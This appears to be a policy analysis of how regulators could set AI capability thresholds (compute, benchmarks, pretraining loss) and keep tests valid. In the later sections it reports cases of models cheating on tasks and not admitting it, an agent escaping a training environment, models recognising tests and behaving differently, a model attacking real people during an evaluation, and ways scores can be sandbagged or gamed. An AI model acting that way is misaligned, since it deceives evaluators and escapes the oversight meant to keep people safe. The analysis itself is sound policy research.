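Because the Act defines the class by comparison with the most advanced models, the threshold must rise as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that some models will drop out of the class as a result. The invented model at 1.66 belongs to the class while GPT-4o is the reference model but leaves it when the regulator switches to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the model could help someone break into a hospital's computers before the switch, it can still do so afterwards.

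There are reasons to accept this. A regulator with limited staff should probably spend its time on models whose abilities nobody has seen before, and a class that only grew would eventually include hundreds of outdated ones. Last year's model is also less useful to an attacker once software companies have fixed the flaws it could find.

Those reasons hold better for some dangers than for others. Companies can fix software within weeks, but no software update protects people against a pathogen. A model that can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon is no less dangerous after a competitor releases a better one. The danger is greater if the model's weights are public, because people can remove its safeguards and keep using it for years.

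The Commission could try to keep such a model in the class by its own decision, but Article 51 requires capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the first route. On a natural reading, the capability part of that standard also rises as the most advanced models improve. An older model might still qualify because many people use it, but it would not qualify if it had only a few users, even if all of them used it for bad purposes.

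Fernandez Llorca, Eriksson and Gomez (2025) suggest a better solution in another study from the same series, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*. They propose two triggers, one for general capability and one based on safety benchmarks for particular dangers. Only models that reach a capability threshold, or that developers intend for high-risk uses, would have to take the expensive safety tests. The safety trigger could stay at a fixed level, so that a model leaves the class only when there is evidence that it can't do a specified kind of harm. This works only if the capability threshold for safety testing doesn't rise with the frontier either, because otherwise older models would escape both triggers.

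### Dangers that common benchmarks don't cover

The second trigger depends on having good safety tests, and the widely used benchmarks don't supply them. In *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), Prandi and colleagues used a language model to sort about 195,000 questions from popular benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. More than half of the relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, although these abilities are central to the risk of losing control of AI.

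The result covers only popular public benchmarks. Other tests do cover these dangers, such as the simulated network attack that CAISI and its British counterpart gave Kimi K3. But tests like that are expensive, need expert staff and are often partly secret, so a developer can't simply run them itself and report a score. Fernandez Llorca and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as still in development and want policymakers to encourage new ones.

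The four tests in the proposed formula have the same limitation. They cover academic knowledge, mathematics and short programs, so their total can only help the regulator choose which models to examine for dangerous abilities.

### Training compute as the trigger

Until the Commission adopts a benchmark rule, most classifications will rest on the 10²⁵ presumption. Its main advantage is that a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will take before it begins, while a benchmark needs a finished model. The compute figure also avoids two problems that can distort benchmark scores, which are models trained on the test answers and badly configured tests.

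*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using compute thresholds as a first filter to find models that may be risky and deserve a closer look. Evaluations and risk assessments of those models should then inform which safeguards are appropriate. The paper also advises regulators to update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

Training compute is a less reliable guide to capability if developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that set performance records, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

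This doesn't show that any Claude model fell below the European threshold, which is ten times lower. It is a bigger problem for California's SB 53, which uses 10²⁶. The word "most" also allows for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to a forum post about the disclosure (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more.

On the same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models, and that it had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI agents hacked a company that hosts AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more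 than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. If so, Anthropic is arguing against its own short-term interest, which makes its argument a little more credible.

Cheaper computing also pushes more models over a compute threshold, because more developers can afford large training runs. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimated that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator who relies on compute must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold over time.

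Regulators have reason to raise the compute threshold as hardware gets cheaper and to lower it as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability by two thirds every year (an invented rate). A developer could then reproduce a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations with about 9 × 10²⁴ two years later, just under the European threshold. Raising the threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable would let such copies fall below it even sooner. No single compute threshold can solve both problems, because the law is concerned with what a model can do, which compute doesn't measure.

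Benchmarks get closer to this, but both triggers currently depend on what developers disclose. AI companies usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that three advocacy groups wrote to EU leaders in November 2026. The groups said that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results.

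The EU could start with the test results. The Commission can't easily count the operations in a company's data centre, but its staff can run six inexpensive tests on any model that is on the market. They should test models on both sides of the compute threshold, because testing only those above 10²⁵ operations would miss efficient models below it. Article 51 already allows this, since the compute figure only creates a presumption and a model can qualify on its capabilities alone.

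## Limiting how far models may exceed people

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI called for limits that compare models with people, rather than with other models as the EU AI Act does. In *People must remain in control of the future*, its chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman ask AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people, may exceed human ability.

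Such a limit would let models outscore human experts on a benchmark, but only by an agreed margin. For example, a rule might bar any model from scoring more than 20 points above experts on a certain test. Applying the rule would require a test, a human baseline on that test and a maximum margin. OpenAI has suggested a measure, but without a human baseline or a maximum margin.

### The call for evolving limits

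*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. A company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. They write that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed-off training environment, and that the pause hurt the company competitively.

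*People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a commentary with the same title as the post, argues that all this amounts to having no limits. That seems too harsh if the conditions for loosening the limits are strict. Drug regulators also allow more once they have seen more evidence. But nobody has written the conditions yet, so Downes could turn out to be right.

A limit set "relative to people" also leaves open which people count and whether they may use AI. Suppose experts score 70% on a test when working alone, and the limit is set 20 points higher, at 90%. With AI assistance, the same experts score 85%. If the rule uses the assisted score, the limit rises to 105%, which no model can exceed, so improvements in AI assistance would have removed the limit.

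### Pachocki's case for pretraining loss

Eight days before that post, OpenAI's chief scientist suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. He thinks most of what modern AI can do comes from this stage, and that other techniques mainly harness those abilities.

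*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who argues that surprising new capabilities mainly emerge when models get better at prediction. He expects more at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that current tests may not cover them. If he is right, a limit on loss would also restrain dangerous abilities that nobody has thought to test for, which a benchmark can't do.

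He proposes that developers commit to common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they meet a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports that one reason for the urgency is that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as early as 2027, and that these could outpace advances in monitoring.

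### From probabilities to perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. An evaluator gives the model the start of a text and looks up the probability it assigned to the token (a word or part of a word) that really comes next. The evaluator repeats this for every token, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results:

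loss = average of −ln(probability of the correct token)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 80%, 50% and 5%, their negative natural logs are 0.22, 0.69 and 3.00. The loss is the average of these, 1.30. The perplexity is 3.7, which means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 3.7 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

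GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models have brought the figure below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. These values can be converted as follows:

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | 1.43 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | 1.10 |
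| 0.69 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.00 |

The last row is the middle of the range where Pachocki expects new capabilities. He describes a model as a compressor because better predictions let a computer store the text in fewer bits, as the last column shows.

Loss changes more smoothly than an exam score because it depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct token, not just on whether the final answer is right. Suppose that probability rises from 1% to 10%. The model would still usually answer wrongly, so its exam score might not change, but its loss on that token falls from 4.6 to 2.3. Across a large body of text, many small improvements like this produce a steady decline in average loss.

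Loss is also hard to saturate. A model's loss keeps falling as its guesses improve, long after it can answer every question on an ordinary exam. Loss can't reach zero, because no one can know in advance what a programmer will name a variable, and differences between models would shrink near the minimum. OpenAI's recent results show no sign that its models are close to that minimum yet.

This measure has two other advantages for a regulator. A developer can track loss during pretraining and stop the run, whereas most benchmarks need a finished model. Loss also falls when a developer finds a more efficient way to pretrain, which a threshold on computing power misses. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, makes the second argument in a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

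### OpenAI's published trend

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed set of code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

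A company with a model at 0.76 would need about two years and nine months to reach 0.70 at the earlier pace, but less than five months at the recent pace. Five months is very little time to agree on a limit and build a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors.

The recent pace might not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, some of the acceleration is OpenAI catching up to where it would have been anyway. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes Don't Worry About the Vase, doubts this but notes that OpenAI itself describes the test data as small, and that it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

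The flat part of the curve is at least as much of a problem for the proposal as the steep part. Mowshowitz points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over part of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 24 points. An official who watched only loss would have concluded that OpenAI was making almost no progress.

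METR has suggested that loss and capability indices can move differently because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Loss measures how well a model predicts the next token, so it doesn't capture how much the model's answer improves when it reasons for several pages first. METR published the hypothesis as a research note, which it reviews less thoroughly than its usual reports.

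### Where people stand on this scale

OpenAI's chart shows only models, so anyone setting a limit on AI "relative to people" would have to add human performance to it. The result would be strange, because language models overtook people at this task years ago.

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models in two experiments, one measuring how often they guessed the next token correctly and the other estimating their perplexity. People did worse in both, even against small models such as GPT-3 Ada, which was of little use for most professional work.

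Ada predicted text better than people do but was far worse than them at nearly everything an employer or an attacker would want done. A rule that no model may predict text better than people would therefore have banned it. A rule that allowed models to be better by a certain margin would avoid this, but the margin still wouldn't measure a lead in useful ability.

People score low on next-token prediction for reasons that have little to do with those abilities. They read for meaning and rarely practise guessing the exact next word. To produce a proper loss, they would also have to assign probabilities across a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens or more. A programmer who could write a better version of a file might still be bad at predicting how a colleague had written it. Next-token prediction therefore has poor construct validity as a measure of how people compare with AI, even if it is a good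 way to compare models with each other.

Lewis compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it. By the same reasoning, a 0.05 drop in loss may not represent the same gain in ability everywhere on the scale. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ", but an IQ score places a person relative to other people, and loss has no such reference point.

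Pachocki seems aware of the difficulty. Two months before proposing the measure, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that intelligence produced by deep learning is not directly comparable to human intelligence. He added that AI can become very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. His own proposal asks for limits on models but does not include people in the measurement. Altman and Brockman's post adopts his measure and adds the comparison with people.

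A second measurement could join the two ideas. Researchers might find, for instance, that models at a certain loss complete software tasks that take skilled people a week, and a legislature might decide that models should not exceed that level. The limit would then use loss as a stand-in for the human comparison, and it would work only as long as a given loss still corresponded to the same ability.

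### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving well. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index:

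| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but differ by 15.5 index points. A hypothetical limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, while their index scores rose from 130 to 140.

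Kaplan works for OpenAI's main competitor, and outsiders can't fully check an internal index. But OpenAI's own chart shows much the same thing, since GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are so close together on it. This objection is hard to answer if loss is the only measure. Pachocki also asked for "other measurements", so the objection counts less against his full proposal than against the simple version that Kaplan's table tests.

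The other two drawbacks concern how companies would respond to a limit. Kaplan argues that a developer could make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model, and with almost no effort, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026). One crude way would be to alter the model so that it always puts 10% of its probability on nonsense tokens. Every correct token would then get 0.9 times its former probability, raising the loss by −ln(0.9), or about 0.105. A loss of 0.69 would become 0.795. In everyday use, a few lines of software could discard the nonsense tokens and restore the original predictions exactly.

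An inspector with access to the model would catch this, but a subtler change to the training data or the test format might look like an ordinary design choice. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy.

Companies can also report different losses for equally good models without intending to cheat. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,300. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other's into 1,600, they report losses per token of 1.00 and 0.81. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would make Anthropic's models appear closer to any limit. OpenAI employees replied that this is easy to adjust for. They are right, since an evaluator can divide by the number of characters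 instead, but both companies would also have to use the same text. At present each measures loss on its own code, and Kaplan notes that only the slopes of the two curves are comparable.

Kaplan's last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. A model that learns from rewards can learn to earn them in ways its developers didn't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (practice tasks with rewards), and according to 凤凰网, it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If he is right, a limit meant to allow more time for safety work could make the models built during that time less safe.

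### Measuring more than loss

Kaplan also proposes tracking a model's general capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Each covers something that loss leaves out. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on something close to a model's ability to evade monitoring.

A limit with two conditions would fix the problem in Kaplan's table. Suppose a rule applied to any model with a loss below 0.88 or an index score above 145 (these thresholds are also invented). It would cover GPT-4.5 because of its loss and o3 because of its index score, but not GPT-4o or o1. However, using the index would bring back the weaknesses of benchmarks, including scores that depend on the choice of tests. Neither condition compares models with people, so the rule would limit how capable models may become without measuring how far ahead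 of anyone they are.

Research speedup is the easiest of these measures to express in human terms, because a company could compare how long its researchers take with and without AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures bear more directly on Altman and Brockman's stated concern, losing control, than a score for predicting code does. But AI could do most of a company's research because it is brilliant or because it is cheap, so its share of the work doesn't measure how far it exceeds people either.

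### How much a cap would slow progress

Kaplan's examples show that models can improve at a fixed loss, but four OpenAI models aren't enough to establish how fast. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated the rate from models with public weights. He took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, measured the loss of the pretrained model behind each one, and fitted a formula that predicts the ECI from loss and release date. The formula's date term shows how much higher newer models score on the ECI at the same loss.

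The estimate was 6.9 ECI points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year. The first rate is 52% of the second, with an interval from 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held under a cap, the cap would slow progress by about half at most.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 ECI points apart. Open models would gain that many points in about a year and a half at their recent pace, and in almost three years at a fixed loss. A cap fixed at one number would therefore still let capability rise every year, and regulators would have to keep tightening it to hold capability steady.

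The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Ivanov also measured loss on web text, code and a mixture of other material, and the choice of material made little difference. This partly answers another of Ord's criticisms, that OpenAI's curve could reflect a growing emphasis on code in training.

But Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models. The sample is small and leaves out DeepSeek V4 Pro, which didn't fit on his machine, and the estimate moves more when he looks at models from only one company. Most importantly, none of these developers was working under a cap. Under a cap, they would move staff and computing power into reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which could speed up progress at a fixed loss, so 52% may well be too low as a forecast of what would remain.

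Halving the pace of progress could still be worthwhile. If a replacement for chain-of-thought monitors takes three years to develop, models would advance less before it was ready. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, objects that companies would keep discovering better algorithms during a pause and could make a sudden jump when it ended. He would rather cap computing power or delay the deployment of new models.

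### No number, verifier or enforcer

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said where the first limit should be. Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of when new capabilities will appear, and he doesn't propose it as the limit. Altman and Brockman leave it to society to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Kaplan names more things to measure but doesn't say at what level a company should stop.

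They haven't agreed on who would check the measurements either. A verifier would need the pretrained model, which companies don't normally release, and test text that the company had never seen. Anthropic comes closest to an answer with its plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. But they would be there at Anthropic's invitation, and would be checking only Anthropic, not whether its competitors also kept to a shared limit.

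This arrangement is difficult partly because developers may withhold evidence that would help their competitors. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's assessment of its research for this reason, so a competitor deciding whether to hold back its own model would have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing that evidence. Loss may be easier to share, because a single number reveals less than a description of research methods, but Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's losses gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

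Pachocki suggested in September that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce safety requirements. OpenAI didn't choose among them or set a penalty in its November post. As of early December, a company whose next model reached a loss of 0.70 would not have broken any agreed limit, and the public might not have found out.

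## Keeping the measure valid once decisions depend on it

Even if companies or legislators agreed on a limit, a verifier and a penalty, the rule would still depend on a test, and tests become less informative over time. Models improve until they answer nearly everything correctly, questions leak, and companies with a stake in the results start trying to influence their scores. Officials can look for signs of each problem.

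### Saturation

FrontierMath's hardest tier, Tier 4, was saturated about 14 months after its launch, which is less time than many legislatures would need to pass a bill. The best score was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated.

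A saturated test is easy to spot, because the leading models' scores bunch together near the top. But a test becomes less precise well before that. On the S-curve of the Rosetta Stone model, scores barely move near the ceiling, so a small error in the score becomes a large error in estimated capability. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, and the curve has slope α, then:

standard error of capability = 1 ÷ (α × √(n × p × (1 − p)))

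For an invented test with 200 questions and the same slope as ARC-AGI, 0.21, the results are:

| Score | Standard error, in ECI points |
| --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 1.1 |
| 97% | 2.0 |
| 99% | 3.4 |

Assuming a perfect answer key, the error at 99% is five times as large as at 50%, so the evaluator would need about 25 times as many questions to offset it.

Saturation also affects evaluators' private tests. A saturated test gives only a lower limit on a model's abilities, but a regulator deciding whether the model is safe needs an upper limit. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and could not establish an upper limit without more hard tasks. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on the trend in earlier models and on information from Anthropic.

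### Leaked questions and faulty marking

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks, each marked by a program that runs tests on the code. OpenAI introduced this version of the benchmark in 2024 and withdrew its support in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), OpenAI's stated reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions.

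Leaked questions raise scores and faulty marking lowers them, so a score can look believable even when both problems are present. Testing with new questions can reveal a leak. Faulty marking is likely when strong models all fail the same tasks and an expert who reads the rejected answers finds nothing wrong with them.

A score can also be too high to reflect skill alone. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of the 500 tasks have tests that reject every correct solution except the original programmer's. A very good programmer who had never seen those solutions would score about 90%. A model that scores 94% must have passed at least 20 of the 50 faulty tasks, probably because it had seen the solutions in training.

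Models can also raise their scores by cheating, even when they lack the skill being tested. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models the AI Security Institute examined cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. Evaluators often have to read the record of a model's actions to detect cheating, so regulators should ask whether anyone read it.

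### Selective reporting

A developer that runs 30 benchmarks can publish only the 12 on which its model did best. To see how much outsiders could find out about published scores, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 results from sources including public leaderboards, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their figures differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

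Readers usually can't find out why the figures differ. For 96.5% of the results, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum reply length, was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of these settings and the developers' contained none.

These figures don't prove that developers hide bad results. Different prompts could explain the differences, and a developer may have published its settings somewhere the database doesn't cover. Scores for the best-known models on popular tests may also be more reliable than the average, as Epoch AI's repeat of GPQA Diamond suggested. But if developers were leaving out bad results, readers would probably not notice.

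Publishing only the best of several scores can mislead regulators even when that score is accurately reported. Suppose a developer tests ten equally good versions of a model, and chance moves each score up or down by about two points (one standard deviation). The best of the ten will on average score about three points above their true level. If the developer publishes only that score, the model looks better than it is, and an independent repeat will probably give a lower figure. A regulator should therefore ask how many versions the developer tested.

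### When developers want low scores

A company wants a high score to attract customers, but it may want a low one if scoring above a threshold brings audits, delays or extra safeguards. It could lower the score by training the model to do worse on the test, or by testing an unchanged model badly. The second is easier to reverse because the customer's version of the model is already as capable as before.

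Hobbhahn and colleagues considered both in their proposal for European regulators. They expect companies to avoid low scores to protect their reputations, because customers use the same benchmarks to choose models. They would also forbid developers to train on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and they expect statistical analysis or whistleblowers to reveal violations. Detailed instructions would limit how badly a developer could run the exam-style tests, and the regulator could check for manipulation by using hidden questions and repeating the test.

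Concern for reputation does little to stop a developer from deliberately lowering the score of a model just above the threshold. The model has to lose only a few points to escape the duties, and few customers would notice. Customers may also have stopped paying attention to the test, as they do once a benchmark is old, in which case a low score wouldn't harm the developer's reputation.

Statistical analysis also has trouble detecting small reductions, because a drop of three points on a 198-question test is about the size of ordinary sampling error. A large drop is easier to detect, especially if the model does well on similar tests. A multiple-choice score far below chance is also suspicious, because a model that avoids the right answer must usually know it. However, a limit on reply length can also push a score far below chance, as it did for DeepSeek R1.

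Tests of AI agents are the hardest to protect. Hobbhahn and colleagues accept that developers can more easily make an agent underperform, because its results depend on the software around the model. They suggest that every agent should at least have tools for running commands, writing Python and editing code. The regulator could go further and supply all of the software around the model, which would leave developers fewer ways to lower the results.

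### Models that recognise a test

A model can also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. This doesn't mean that it concluded it was every time, or that it acted differently as a result.

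Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that test recognition in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of US models in a few months.

Anthropic has tried to measure when a model's recognition that it is being tested affects what it does. In 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, tools for reading the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Without that estimate, officials can't correct the test results for the effect.

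Experiments that vary what a model is told are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in an environment that gave them an incentive to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

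Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models at OpenAI. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. This fits peralice's result, since the added line named what was being tested. But all six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, so recognizing an evaluation does not always make a model look safer than it is.

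Test awareness affects capability tests differently. A model that recognises a chemistry exam still has to get the chemistry right, so a high score remains good evidence of capability unless the model cheated or had seen the answers. A low score is less reliable, because a model could in principle recognise the exam and deliberately underperform. None of these experiments showed a model doing so on an academic test.

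In tests of conduct, good results become doubtful, but bad conduct still counts even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. In July 2026, during one of the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

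Models' ability to recognise that they are being tested therefore casts most doubt on low capability scores and good conduct, the two results that would reassure a regulator. For conduct, the remedy is to also observe models outside fixed tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that try to provoke bad behaviour.

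### Whether rules inherit a test's decay

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that regulation based on benchmarks stands on an unreliable foundation, because a test loses validity as models improve and the rule built on it loses validity too. In their model, each question adds to a test's validity as follows:

contribution = weight × closeness to the frontier × (1 − exposure)

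Closeness is highest when a question is about as hard as the best models can manage. Exposure runs from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers have fully learned or optimised for. Suppose 80 of a test's 100 equally weighted questions are now far too easy. If the other 20 are at the frontier but have an exposure of 0.5, the test is only as useful as ten secret frontier questions.

The test's validity then changes over time:

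next year's validity = (1 − decay rate) × this year's validity + renewal

If a test loses 40% of its validity each year and experts add the equivalent of ten fresh questions each year, its validity settles at the equivalent of 25 fresh questions (10 ÷ 0.4). If faster progress doubles the decay rate to 80%, it settles at 12.5, and experts have to write twice as many questions to get back to 25. Esposito and Zhang expect the cost to more than double, because each new question must also be harder and fewer people can write it. They add that private test makers will spend too little on new questions, since most of the benefit goes to others.

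Esposito and Zhang's evidence is data on the pay of more than 1,000 professionals from micro1, a company that hires people for AI training and evaluation work. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium over their usual pay that was about 28 percentage points higher than the premium for workers on the easiest quarter. This suggests that the necessary experts are scarce, at least on this platform. The data don't measure how fast any benchmark decays, which Esposito and Zhang list among the open questions.

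Some tests also don't need an author who can solve them. Evaluators can ask a model to prove an unsolved theorem in Lean, or to make a program run faster, and let a computer check the result. Evaluators can keep writing such tasks after models overtake the experts, but only in fields where results can be checked automatically. The argument that experts able to write tests are scarce is much stronger for legal judgment or medical advice.

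Whether a rule inherits the decay depends on how the rule uses the score. One rule might start a duty at a fixed score of 80%. Another might apply to models that match the most advanced ones, as the EU AI Act does:

| Problem with the test | Duty starts at 80% | Duty applies to the most advanced models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Saturation | Still works, since a model at 97% is clearly above 80% | Fails, because the test can't separate the leaders |
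| Leaked questions | Some weaker models fall under the duty | Inflated scores can set the standard too high and let other models escape |
| Deliberately low scores | Capable models escape | Capable models escape |

Esposito and Zhang are therefore right about comparative rules, but they overstate the problem for fixed thresholds. Saturation makes a fixed threshold less useful for choosing which of many models to examine first, but it doesn't make the threshold's classifications wrong.

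The European proposal shows how quickly tests written into a rule can lose their value. Of its six suggested tests, Hobbhahn and colleagues already thought in 2025 that HumanEval might be saturated, and they expected MMLU-Pro to follow soon. OpenAI abandoned a third, SWE-bench Verified, in February 2026. A law that named all six would soon have depended on several weak tests. The proposal's six-monthly updates would avoid this if someone has the staff and authority to make them.

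### A maintenance procedure

Before publishing any questions, the test makers write more than they need, have other experts check the answers, and randomly divide the questions into a public set and a private one. The random split makes the two sets about equally hard, so a difference between a model's scores points to a leak. If each set has 200 questions and a model scores 90% on the public set and 78% on the private one, the 12-point difference is well outside the 95% margin of error of about 7 points.

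A private question can leak the first time an evaluator uses it. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer receives the question. To prevent a leak, the evaluator can run the model on its own computers or get a binding promise that the developer won't keep the questions. An evaluator that does neither should replace the questions after one use.

An independent body then repeats the developer's test. It can't repeat every test, so it should start with models near the threshold and add a random sample of those that scored well below it. Without the random sample, a developer that wanted a very low score could count on nobody checking it. The body should publish its own settings and the developer's, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts, time limits and computing budget, along with the number of versions tested.

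Each test also needs an expiry date, after which the regulator must renew or replace it. Judging by FrontierMath's 14 months, a year is a long time for a test at the frontier. The old threshold should stay in force until the new one is ready. Otherwise, a company could escape its duties by delaying the replacement.

Work on a replacement test has to begin while leading models still get many of the old test's questions wrong. If the top score on FrontierMath's hardest tier had risen steadily, it would have been about 58% six months before it reached 97.6%. A regulator that needs six months to write and check new questions should probably start when leading models get about half of the old ones right.

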